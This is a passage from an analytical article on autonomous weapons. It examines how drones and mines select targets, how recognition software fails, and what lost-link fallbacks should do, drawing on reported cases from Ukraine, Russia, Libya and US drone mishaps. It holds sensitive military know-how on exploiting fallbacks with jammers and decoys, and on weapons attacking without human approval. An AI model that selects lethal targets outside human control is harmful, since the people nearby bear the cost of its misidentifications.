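Suppose that a mine makes this mistake once in 1,000 passages. If one harmless vessel passes each day, the chance of at least one wrong attack over 90 days is about 9 percent. With ten a day, it is 59 percent. These illustrative figures assume that each passage is an independent test, which is doubtful if the same ferry passes every morning. Fido, by contrast, searched for only ten minutes, so few vessels could come within its range.

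A mine can also outlast the reason for laying it, a danger that the 1907 Hague rules tried to limit for contact mines. After a ceasefire begins, a mine will stay active unless it has a timer or can receive a signal to switch off. A vessel sending that signal with the acoustic modem from the lake and coastal trials would have to come within 5.5 kilometres, well inside the range of a CAPTOR's torpedo.

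## What does the machine take over when the link fails?

An operator usually controls an attack drone when it takes off, whereas a torpedo or a mine works without one from the start. If the drone's link then fails, software can take over anything from holding a course to choosing what to attack. The table lists these functions in order, from the one that leaves the most to the operator to the one that leaves the least.

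| Rung | What the software does | What a person has already decided | What no person decides once the link is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Estimates the drone's position and follows a route | The target or destination | Corrections to the course |
| Target lock | Tracks and homes in on an object an operator has marked | Which object to attack | Whether to call off the attack |
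| Re-acquisition | Searches for the marked object after losing sight of it | Which object to attack | Whether the object it finds is the same one |
| Bounded search | Searches a set area for a category of object and attacks a match | The category and the area | Which object to attack |
| Unbounded search | Searches for a category of object with no set area | The category and the moment of launch | Which object to attack, and where |

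The largest step is from re-acquisition to bounded search. On the first three rungs, a person has picked out a particular target, but on the last two, a person has only described a kind of target and the weapon chooses which object to attack, which is called target selection. Every drone runs out of battery or fuel, so no search is literally unbounded. Whether a search counts as bounded depends on whether a person set the limits and had a good idea of what was inside them.

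The share of an attack that software performs is a poor guide to a weapon's place on the ladder. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that a company had automated 95 percent of an interceptor drone's attack, according to the news agency UNIAN. The remaining 5 percent includes the most important decision, because an operator still chooses the target and orders the attack.

### Position, tracking and recognition

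Most of this software works from camera images, but it uses them in different ways. In map-matching, an onboard computer estimates the drone's position by finding where the camera's view of the ground best fits stored satellite images. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this in the 1980s.

Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometres wide along the border, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Some use map-matching to follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. The Lyutyi, a drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route alone, but an operator mostly steers the final approach. Ukrainian officials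 wouldn't tell CSIS how the operator stays in contact with the drone.

Map-matching can fail if snow, floods or shelling have made the ground look different from the stored picture, or if one field looks much like the next. The drone then miscalculates its position, and an error of 200 metres may lead it to attack whatever stands 200 metres from the intended target. A related method estimates the drone's movement by comparing successive images. Drones made by the American company Skydio could at first use this method only below an altitude of 30 metres, because their cameras could make out too few features on the ground from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

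Tracking follows one patch of the image from frame to frame. A simple tracker does not need to identify what the patch shows, so it can follow a bush as readily as a tank. It can fail when the object turns, disappears behind something or passes close to a similar object. The tracker may then lock onto the background or a neighbouring vehicle, and the drone will fly towards that instead.

Recognition software assigns an object to a category, such as "truck", that it has learned from thousands of example images. It can miss a real target or accept a false one, and it identifies a type of object rather than an individual. A correctly identified object may still not be a lawful target. CSIS lists infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans among the objects that software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System can identify, and both soldiers and families use minivans.

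The effect of false matches depends on what else is in the search area. If a road carries m military trucks and c civilian ones, the chance that a truck the software labels "military" really is military is:

P = r·m/(r·m + f·c)

Suppose, for illustration, that the software correctly labels 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly labels 5 percent of civilian trucks as military. With equal numbers of each, a truck labeled military is military about 95 percent of the time. With 19 civilian trucks for every military one, that falls to 49 percent, even though the software's error rates are unchanged. This is why a test on a range full of tanks is a poor guide to the danger of searching a public road.

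### A truck disappears into smoke

The line between re-acquisition and target selection is less clear than it looks in the table. Suppose an operator marks a truck and the link then fails. Smoke hides the truck for five seconds, and two similar trucks emerge. If the machine attacks one of them, it is unclear whether it has re-acquired the marked truck or selected a new target.

The marked truck's last known position may not be enough to tell which of the two trucks it is. At 50 kilometres an hour it would have travelled about 70 metres, but it may have slowed down or stopped. The software can also compare colour, shape and load. If the marked truck had an open bed and only one of the two does, an attack on that truck is probably still the one the operator ordered.

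If the trucks look the same, the marked truck could be the first, the second, or still in the smoke. If these three possibilities are equally likely, an attack on either truck has a one-in-three chance of hitting the right one. Even if the first possibility is 1.5 times as likely as each of the others, an attack on the first truck has only a 43 percent chance (1.5/3.5) of hitting the right one.

The operator's mark no longer distinguishes between the two trucks, so a rule in the software has to, perhaps by taking the nearer one. When that rule determines who is hit, it seems more accurate to say that the machine has selected the target than that it has selected nothing. One could argue the opposite, because the designers meant the machine to attack only the marked truck, and hitting the other would be a mistake about identity that a human pilot could also make. The American definition of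 a semi-autonomous weapon gives this argument some support, since it depends on what the weapon is meant to engage.

A good way to classify such a weapon is by what it would do if neither truck matched well. It is trying to re-acquire the marked target if it would break off, but searching for a category of target if it would attack the best available truck, even though the search began with an operator's mark. The engineer who sets how close a match must be for the weapon to attack therefore makes part of the decision long before the flight. The classification also depends on what the operator approved. If the operator had chosen a whole military convoy and both trucks belonged to it, attacking either would be within that choice.

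In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says his guidance system has learned to recognise objects such as cars and motorcycles. If he sets a point near a car during the approach, from 2 to 3 kilometres away, the system moves the point onto the car. This corrects an imprecise mark when only one car is in view, but when two cars are close together, the correction could decide which one the drone hits.

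### Locking on to a chosen target

The best-documented systems are on the second rung. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes TFL-1, a guidance module for several types of drone. The company showed CSIS how its guidance works. A pilot finds a moving truck in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm tracks the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. CSIS put the price of the company's module at $50 to $100 and said dozens of manufacturers were already using it.

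CSIS also describes VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems of this kind. The pilot confirms the target by eye before locking on and can still make small corrections on the way down if the link still works. VGI-9 has a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction through a jammed area. This is simpler than navigation because the drone keeps going the same way until the pilot can regain control.

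Target lock is useful partly because small jammers have a short range. CSIS puts the radius of portable jammers that protect valuable equipment at roughly 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who can lock on from a kilometre away does so before the drone enters that zone. Long-range jamming is harder to counter because it can cut the link before the pilot has found a target.

The evidence that target lock exists and works is strong, because makers, pilots and outside researchers describe it in much the same way. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, told Business Insider in August 2026 that target lock was very useful. According to UNIAN's summary, he added that all the systems then on the battlefield kept a person in the loop to a considerable degree. 24 Канал quotes a major in another drone regiment as saying that his unit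 uses automatic tracking and final guidance but no drones that choose their own targets.

Some official descriptions leave it less clear whether an operator approves the target. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports the defence ministry's account of drones that strike up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator controls the drone until it reaches a designated grid, where onboard systems take over, recognise military equipment and assign a tracking marker to a valid target. The ministry's account doesn't mention an operator approving that marker. If approval is required, this is assisted target lock; otherwise it is bounded search.

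How autonomous a weapon appears can depend on a single word in a report. UNIAN quotes the ministry as saying that the guidance system of another drone, the LITAVR, "identifies the target". El HuffPost, summarising the same Business Insider article, says the system identifies the *selected* target, which would leave the choice with a person.

### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that when some of these drones lost their signal, they used artificial intelligence to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target.

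This account could fit either of two rungs. If each route led to a particular parked bomber, a person had chosen the target and the software only finished the attack. If the warhead would activate for any suitable aircraft along the route, the drone was carrying out a narrow bounded search. An air base is one of the easier places for such a search, because large parked aircraft are distinctive and civilians are unlikely to be next to them. Ukraine's claim is weak evidence of autonomous target selection. It doesn't establish how many drones lost contact or how many of the 41 aircraft those drones hit.

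### Drones with no antenna

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted Russian V2U drones found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but enough computing power for AI software. It also reports that V2Us have been observed selecting targets independently and flying in groups, with visual markings for coordination. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that Ukrainian intelligence believes the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs.

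A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody steers the drone after launch. It is weaker evidence that the drone selects targets, because a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. An analyst quoted in United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* considered the V2U's machine vision less autonomous than target selection, comparing it to a self-guiding warhead. To settle the question, investigators would need to know what the software accepts as a target.

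On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that about six drones flew together without sending radio signals. Inside the one that exploded, Ukrainian experts found an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer with terrain images and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to attack. In their reconstruction, people chose the petrol station and the drone then chose an object there, probably propane tanks.

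That would be bounded search, though in a very small area. The human choice of a civilian petrol station had already put people in danger, whichever object the drone picked. Misidentification also does not seem to explain where the explosion happened, since The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building.

Nearly all the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how people see Russian weapons. Reporters did photograph Nvidia modules in two other drones, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. That July, Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, had reported another Molniya with a camera and computer but no control antenna. He said autonomous target selection was in early combat testing on both sides, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

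Ukraine has acknowledged tests of its own. According to Censor.NET, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing civilians. This limits Zhluktenko's statement that people choose targets, though it may still be true of systems in ordinary service.

An earlier Ukrainian test reportedly did kill people. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs a drone company, told New Scientist that a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had launched ten quadcopters with a "Terminator" mode. According to HuffPost Greece, they flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then searched for targets, with no video or other connection to a person. Piloted drones later found what Kokhanovskyi described as a couple of soldiers and a truck. There is no footage of the attacks, and he didn't supervise the test. Small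 Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

### What did the UN report about the Kargu-2?

Years before these reports, many people credited a Turkish drone with the first autonomous attack on humans. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in Libya the previous year. The panel wrote, in a passage reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and engaged the troops. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

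The passage doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 was working autonomously in any particular attack. According to KPBS (2021), an operator can also fly it manually. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel doesn't state for certain that such a weapon killed anyone. The panel reports significant casualties among Haftar's forces but attributes the attacks on them to ordinary drones as well. The passage also gives no search area, so it doesn't show whether a person had set limits.

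The manufacturer's statements don't settle whether the Kargu attacked autonomously in Libya. According to The Independent, STM had said that the drone used object classification to select and engage targets. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that after the UN report, STM denied the drone could strike autonomously. Companies have reason to claim more for a product when selling it than when answering critics. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence that an autonomous weapon killed someone, though it shows that UN experts considered this possible.

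| System | Highest rung claimed | Who supplied the evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1, VGI-9 and similar modules | Target lock | Makers, pilots and researchers | Strong |
| Spiderweb drones | Target lock or bounded search | Ukrainian government | Weak for target selection |
| V2U | Search, limits unknown | Ukrainian specialists, via CSIS | Good for the missing link, weaker for target selection |
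| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Bounded search | Ukrainian investigators, partly seen by reporters | Moderate |
| "Terminator" quadcopters | Bounded search | One manufacturer | Weak |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Search, limits unknown | UN panel; maker denies it | Weak |

None of these cases is good evidence of unbounded search.

### Do hit rates really reach 80 percent?

The most widely quoted performance figure comes from the 2025 CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Here "navigation" includes the final flight towards a target that an operator has confirmed. The study is based on interviews with people who use or make these systems, and the figure wasn't measured in a controlled trial.

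The study also says that success becomes three to four times more likely, which doesn't fully match its other figures, since a rise from 10–20 to 70–80 percent would make success 3.5 to eight times as likely. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. If guidance brought everyone to 75 percent, ordinary pilots would be at least five times as successful, but the best pilots' success rate might not even double.

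CSIS adds that crews may need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. At a success rate of p, each success takes an average of 1/p drones. Eight or nine drones implies a rate of 11 to 12 percent, so this comparison is also with ordinary pilots. At 75 percent, the average would be 1.3 drones.

The standard for success is also fairly generous. Drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but may miss the weak point needed to destroy it. As with piloted drones, the success rate also depends on which sorties are counted. If only 60 percent of sorties get as far as locking on, because of jamming, faults and bad weather, and 80 percent of those hit, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent.

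Manufacturers' figures are more precise but no easier to check. ZIR System claims that its software detects and locks on to targets from 1 kilometre away, can operate autonomously up to 3 kilometres away, and is accurate to about 90 centimetres. Pilots' accounts are better evidence that the software is useful than of how often it hits. Mex, for example, described one 20-kilometre strike, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, that he said he could not have made without the extra guidance. People in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions.

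There seems to be no public, independent comparison of similar pilots attacking similar targets with and without guidance. Guidance probably improves results substantially, because so many drones lose contact in the last few hundred metres. The claim of 70 to 80 percent is plausible for drones that lock on in good conditions, but there is little basis for applying it to every drone a crew launches.

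A high hit rate doesn't show that a weapon has chosen the right target, so these figures are much stronger evidence for target lock than for autonomous search.

### Decoys, weather and moving targets

Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery. With target lock, the tracker follows whatever the operator marks, so a decoy has to deceive the operator. In an autonomous search, it has to deceive the software. CSIS says that AI can detect decoys and camouflage that people miss, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its software compares shape, surface texture and heat. The ability to detect decoys may be temporary, since a model that recognises last month's decoys may fail on a new design until developers retrain it.

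Russian crews have painted zebra-like stripes on vehicles, apparently to stop recognition software from matching them with the shapes it has learned. Developers could respond by setting the software to accept weaker matches, but it would then mistake more other vehicles for tanks as well as finding more disguised ones. An operator using target lock can reject these false matches before the attack, but nobody can do so during an autonomous search.

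Fog, rain, snow and darkness make both ordinary and infrared cameras less effective. They also make it harder for a pilot to choose a target, so they can weaken the human decision as well as the machine's guidance. Radar or sound can replace some of the missing information, but CSIS notes that these also have limits.

Moving targets are one of the better reasons to let software steer. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds for FPV pilots, during which a truck at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 to 42 metres. That delay seems long for a direct analog link, but even in half a second the truck would move 7 metres, about its own length. Onboard guidance avoids the delay. ZIR System claims to hit vehicles travelling at up to 64 kilometres an hour, and CSIS puts the figure for VGI-9 at 80.

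The direction of approach also affects how long an attack continues without human control. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that locks on from 1 kilometre away will reach a truck driving towards it at 50 in about 24 seconds. Chasing the same truck from behind would take about 72 seconds. The longer chase gives the software more time to correct the drone's course, but if the link has failed, the truck could enter a village during that time and nobody could call off the attack.

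## What should a weapon do when it loses contact?

When a drone loses its link, it follows its lost-link behaviour, or fallback, which its designers or crew programmed in advance. It could keep chasing a truck, turn back, wait for the signal to return or blow itself up. Tracking and recognition software determine which of these the drone can do alone, but people choose which it will do. The best choice depends on when the link fails, because a fallback that makes sense a few seconds before impact may be indefensible while the operator is still looking for a target.

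### Noticing that the link has failed

An operator with no new command to give may send nothing, so silence doesn't prove the link has failed. To show that the link still works, the operator's equipment can send short messages, usually called heartbeats, at regular intervals. Software on the drone restarts a timer each time one arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the software treats the link as lost and starts the fallback.

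A timeout that is too short causes false alarms, because some messages go missing even on a working link. If a fraction q of them does, and each loss is independent, the chance that k messages in a row all go missing is:

P = qᵏ

Suppose the operator's equipment sends one heartbeat a second and a fifth of them are lost. With a three-second timeout, the drone would wrongly conclude it had lost contact about six times in a 15-minute flight. With a ten-second timeout, this would happen less than once in 10,000 flights. Real losses come in clusters, since a building can block many messages in a row, so false alarms would be more common than this. Each one wastes part of a flight. If the fallback is an autonomous attack, a false alarm also takes the decision away from an operator who could still make it.

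The wheeled robot that Barajas and colleagues tested had a similar problem detecting interference. Ordinary noise often crossed a fixed threshold, so their improved detector had to report jamming three times in a row before the robot changed radios.

A timeout that is too long leaves the drone moving without control. Jauns.lv reported that Krists Avots, who heads a defence programme at the Latvian start-up accelerator UniLab, told Latvian Radio that a ground drone can hit a tree after half a second without a link. Aircraft have more room, so they can wait longer. A civil drone described in a manual from the delivery company DroneUp waits five seconds before it turns for home, the US Army's Shadow reconnaissance aircraft waits 15, and the much larger Global Hawk 30. At 100 kilometres an hour, an aircraft travels about 140, 420 and 830 metres in those times.

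The drone's behavior during the timeout also matters. According to Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), the company's X10 drone stops and hovers if a pilot was flying it by hand, but continues any automated task until the timeout ends. A Hornet's final dive takes five to nine seconds, so a weapon that continued its task for 15 seconds would complete such a dive before its fallback started.

A heartbeat proves only that a transmitter is working. If a jammer blocks the video but not the commands, heartbeats will still reach the drone and the timer will never run out, even though the operator can no longer see. Designers could prevent this by making the operator's equipment stop sending heartbeats when the video stops.

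### The possible fallbacks

| Behaviour | What it assumes | Whom it can endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Working navigation, enough battery or fuel, a safe route | The crew, if the warhead is live or the enemy follows the drone home |
| Loiter and retry | The jamming will stop before the fuel runs out | People below when it does run out |
| Climb or move to regain the signal | Terrain or distance caused the loss | Other aircraft |
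| Land | Clear ground below | People at the landing site, and whoever finds the weapon |
| Disarm or self-destruct | A reliable fuze and, if the place matters, an accurate position | Anyone nearby when it explodes, or anyone who trusts a disarming mechanism that failed |
| Continue to the designated target | The tracker still has the right object, and the reasons for attacking it still hold | People who have come near the target since the operator marked it |
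| Search under earlier permission | Accurate recognition software and an area that contains what planners expected | Anyone there who resembles a target, or is close to something that does |

A fallback can combine several of these. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a published set of instructions for the Shadow, describes a plan that the crew loads before launch. After the 15-second timeout, the aircraft flies to a chosen holding point and circles there. If it has not regained the link after an hour, it stops its engine and releases a parachute. A weapon could likewise take a harmless, reversible step quickly and delay the final one, for example by breaking off its search after a few seconds but waiting much longer before destroying itself.

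When a Global Hawk drone loses contact, it climbs. FlightGlobal describes one that lost its link while spiralling down to land at a base in California. After 30 seconds it began to climb and sent an alert to air traffic control, and it soon regained contact and resumed its approach. The manufacturer suspected a dead zone directly above the ground station, and moving away from a dead zone restores the link. Climbing is less reliable against jamming, because it may restore the operator's line of sight but can also expose the drone to jammers that hills had been blocking.

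Returning requires navigation, which jamming often disrupts at the same time as the link. Lamprecht's civil drone manual, *Dual Loss of Navigation Systems and Link*, warns that an aircraft that loses both will start landing at once, unable to hold its position, and may injure someone. A weapon that lands this way may also have a live warhead. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, Finnish police said that a Ukrainian drone that crashed in Finland in March 2026 was carrying an unexploded warhead. Saving enough battery for the trip home also cuts a drone's reach by about half.

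Searching for a target without contact demands the most of a weapon's software. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert described an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where it could search alone if it lost contact. He was much more worried about a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, because an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

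### When the fallback fails

In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but it flew 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington (FlightGlobal, 2010). The Navy blamed a software fault. Commanders had to consider whether to let it run out of fuel and hope it landed in a field, or shoot it down over a populated area. According to DefenceTalk, the military was about to send up fighter jets when operators regained control after 20 minutes.

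A Shadow drone flew much further in 2017. It lost contact just after launch in Arizona and should have returned or circled, but it turned sharply and flew away. A hiker later found it in a tree in Colorado, 623 miles away, according to The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017). CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* adds that the Army had searched near the launch site and concluded that the aircraft had probably crashed and disintegrated there. If the drone had circled for an hour and then deployed a parachute, it would have landed near the launch site.

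Unlike those two aircraft, the MQ-9 Reaper that stopped responding over Afghanistan in September 2009 was armed. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area, according to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reports that the drone was heading for Tajikistan and that an F-15E fighter hit it with a missile after repeated attempts to regain control had failed.

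These cases show that the fallback software can also go wrong, at a time when nobody can correct it. They don't show how often fallbacks fail, since a drone that returns safely rarely makes the news. All three aircraft were large enough for radar or other aircraft to follow for at least part of the way, but a small attack drone that flies off in the wrong direction may disappear.

In a more recent failure, Ukraine lost control of four naval drones about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast on the afternoon of June 4, 2026 (Pricop, *Ucraina a venit cu explicații pentru explozia dronei din Portul Constanța*, 2026). Ukraine suspected Russian electronic warfare (Popescu, *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*, 2026). At about 5:50 the next morning, one of the four turned up in the Romanian port of Constanța. It detonated at 10:30 (MarineLink, *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates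 in Constanta Port*, 2026), while officials were examining it to deactivate it (The Maritime Executive, *Ukraine Blames Jamming as Drone Strays into Romanian Port and Explodes*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, because the authorities had cleared the area.

The boat's engine was probably running for most of the way to the coast, so its fallback either failed or never included stopping. Ukraine's navy said that the boat had drifted, but it covered 250 kilometres between that afternoon and 5:50 the next morning, an average of 14 to 21 kilometres an hour, which is much faster than an ordinary sea current. A running engine does not support the speculation, also reported by The Maritime Executive, that the boat was homing in on energy infrastructure. The explosion may have come from a self-destruct system, but The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026) cites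 only a social media post for that.

Romania's defence minister then asked Ukraine to make its naval drones destroy themselves if they entered Romanian waters, according to RT's *NATO member asks Ukraine to add self-destruct function to stray drones*. RT is a Russian state outlet with an interest in publicising the dispute. An explosion at sea is better than one in a port. But the drone would have to detect when it had crossed the boundary, and spoofing could make it explode too early, perhaps beside a ship, or not at all. Self-deactivation, which a treaty already requires for some types of landmine, avoids the blast but leaves people to handle explosives that may still be live.

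### One flight, cut at three moments

Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack a rocket launcher that a reconnaissance crew has seen near a village 20 kilometres away. The drone flies at 120 kilometres an hour, carries a live warhead and can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. Its software can also track a marked object and recognise common types of vehicle.

If the link fails in transit, 8 kilometres from the start, the operator has not yet chosen a target and the drone is far from any. It may only be passing a small jammer. One with a radius of 300 metres affects at most 600 metres of the route, which the drone crosses in 18 seconds, so it makes sense to hold course for perhaps half a minute. If contact doesn't return, the drone should go back to the last place where it had a good signal and wait there. If the link is still down after that, it should fly home or to an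 empty place that the crew chose before launch. It should not fly on towards the village, because that would bring a live warhead closer to people the operator can't see.

Now suppose the link fails six minutes later, as the operator is searching the edge of the village. The operator has seen two trucks but has not marked anything, so no person has yet chosen an object to attack. Holding course for half a minute would carry the drone another kilometre, possibly over houses, so the drone should climb and retreat immediately. An autonomous attack is most tempting at this point, because the launcher is probably close and the software might well find it. Unless someone has authorised a search in advance, within limits of target, place and time, such an attack would replace a decision the operator was still making with the software's choice. The American directive on autonomous weapons makes a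 similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications.

If the link fails after the operator has marked the launcher, when the drone is 250 metres away and 7.5 seconds from impact, the drone should normally continue. A person has seen the launcher and decided to attack it, and breaking off would send a live warhead over or past the village with no one in control. But if smoke hides the launcher and the software can't find a close match, the drone should climb away rather than attack the next best object.

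Even after designation, the time remaining matters. If an operator would find a reason to call off the attack at an average rate of r per second, the chance of such a reason arising in t seconds is:

1 − e^(−r·t)

If r is one in 1,000, a value chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 0.7 percent over 7.5 seconds but 7 percent over a 72-second chase of a moving truck. A designer could therefore let a drone finish a short dive but make it abandon a long chase.

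No single fixed response to lost contact suits the whole flight. Returning is safe in transit, but if a drone always returns, a jammer beside the target can stop it every time. Continuing is reasonable in the final dive but would be reckless a minute earlier, over a village. The software therefore has to track whether the operator has marked a target and how long ago.

### What the opponent can do with a fallback

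If jamming makes a drone abort, a jammer is a cheap defence, because it can protect the same trench again an hour later and doesn't have to destroy the drone or deceive its operator. But a drone that flies home can try again. Enemy jamming brought down 31 drones in every 100 of Jajcay's sorties. If those drones had flown home instead, his team would have hit the same number of targets but used 1.6 drones for each success instead of 2.3.

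If jamming triggers an autonomous search, the opponent decides when the operator stops choosing the target. By switching on a jammer early, before the operator has seen much, the opponent can start the search among decoys. Suppose that there are one real launcher and four inflatable ones, and that the software accepts a real launcher 90 percent of the time and an inflatable one 80 percent of the time. If the drone picks at random among the objects it accepts, the chance that any attack it makes will hit the real launcher is only about:

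0.9/(0.9 + 4 × 0.8) = 22 percent

An operator faced with good decoys might not have done much better, but could at least have waited, looked from another angle or asked another crew. An unscrupulous opponent could also trigger the weapon's search near civilians and publish the result, or trigger it near the attacker's own troops.

A drone that continues only if its operator has already marked a target gives the opponent less to exploit. Jamming in the last 250 metres doesn't stop the attack and can't make the software choose a new target. The opponent has to jam the drone earlier, when it is farther away, and in open space a jammer needs 64 times the power to produce the same interference at 2 kilometres as at 250 metres. The opponent therefore has more reason to use large jammers, which are easier to find and attack than the small ones in trenches. This rule doesn't help a crew whose target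 moves before anyone can mark it.

There is already evidence from the war that opponents study fallbacks. Russian drones turned back when jammed, and the Ukrainian officer whom Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed used this to hold them in one place until their fuel ran out. In The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesperson accuses Russia of going further and deliberately redirecting Ukrainian long-range drones into the Baltic states. One drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia in May 2026, and the political crisis that followed ended with the prime minister announcing her resignation. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that stray drones were still causing alerts in November, when NATO jets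 took off after at least four entered Baltic airspace.

Russia benefits when Ukrainian drones hit the Baltic states, but that doesn't prove it intended them to. According to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026), the likely cause is interference with satellite navigation, and it is unclear whether Russia was steering the drones or merely protecting its ports. Such interference would mean that the drones had lost their position, but not necessarily their link to an operator. A drone that hit the chimney of an Estonian power station in March was less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Some of the targets were 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and over that distance a heading error of less than 3 degrees is enough to miss by 50 kilometres. Defensive jamming could therefore explain the pattern without deliberate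 redirection.

### Does it help to keep the fallback secret?

An opponent who knows where a jammed drone will circle can put a gun there. Keeping the fallback secret helps, but not for long, because an opponent can learn it by jamming a few drones and watching them. Wreckage can also reveal it. The Molniya that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia contained an unencrypted computer, and Ukrainian experts read its software.

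Varying the lost-link plan works for longer, because if the crew chooses a new holding point, route and waiting time for each flight, a captured drone reveals only the plan for a finished mission. But other people need to know the plan too. In the United States, a lost-link procedure should include the route, altitudes, circling points and places to end the flight, and air traffic controllers must have these details available, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that even differences between manufacturers' procedures make drones harder for controllers to predict. Near the front, the soldiers under a returning drone's route need to know the plan, as do friendly air-defence crews, who may otherwise shoot the drone down.

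A weapon that loses contact can endanger people outside the war, as the boat at Constanța did. Ukraine warned Romania that it had lost control of the boat, and the warning may well have saved lives. The officials trying to deactivate the boat would also have needed to know whether it could destroy itself, and when.

A sensible compromise is to vary where the drone goes but keep the rule on whether it may attack fixed. Switching randomly between aborting and attacking might confuse an opponent, but the operator would then be launching the weapon without knowing whether a lost signal would start an attack.

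### When silence meant no

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear bombers in the 1950s. Warning of a Soviet attack might come too late for bombers still on the ground, but it might also be false. The US Air Force told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* that its bombers had been under orders since March 1, 1958, to take off automatically in a defence emergency. The procedure was called "Fail Safe" and later became known as positive control. Before launch, crews learned the point on their route at which they had to turn back unless they had received a "go" message. If jamming blocked that message, they would turn back rather than attack.

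Under the opposite rule, a weapon attacks unless someone sends a veto, which jamming would block. The meaning of silence therefore matters more than the quality of the link. If silence means no, a false "yes" becomes more dangerous, because an opponent who could imitate the order might send the bombers on. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes the precautions against this. Crews had to check the order with their base, run several cross-checks on the message and its frequency, and then receive another confirmation. The turn-back point also varied with every mission, a useful variation because it left the rule unchanged.

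In the Air Force's tests the "go" message reached 95 percent of the aircraft, so about one bomber in 20 would have turned back from a war that its commanders had ordered. If failures were independent, two bombers sent to the same target would both have missed the message only once in 400 attempts. But jamming could cut off a whole formation, so the failures would not have been independent. The memorandum also claimed that a launch on a false alarm would not involve "the slightest risk", which was too optimistic. Burr (2010), a historian of nuclear weapons, notes that B-52s on a related programme of continuous airborne patrols crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and scattered radioactive debris. A rule about when a weapon may attack doesn't make the weapon safe to fly, as the drones with live warheads in Finland and Romania also showed.

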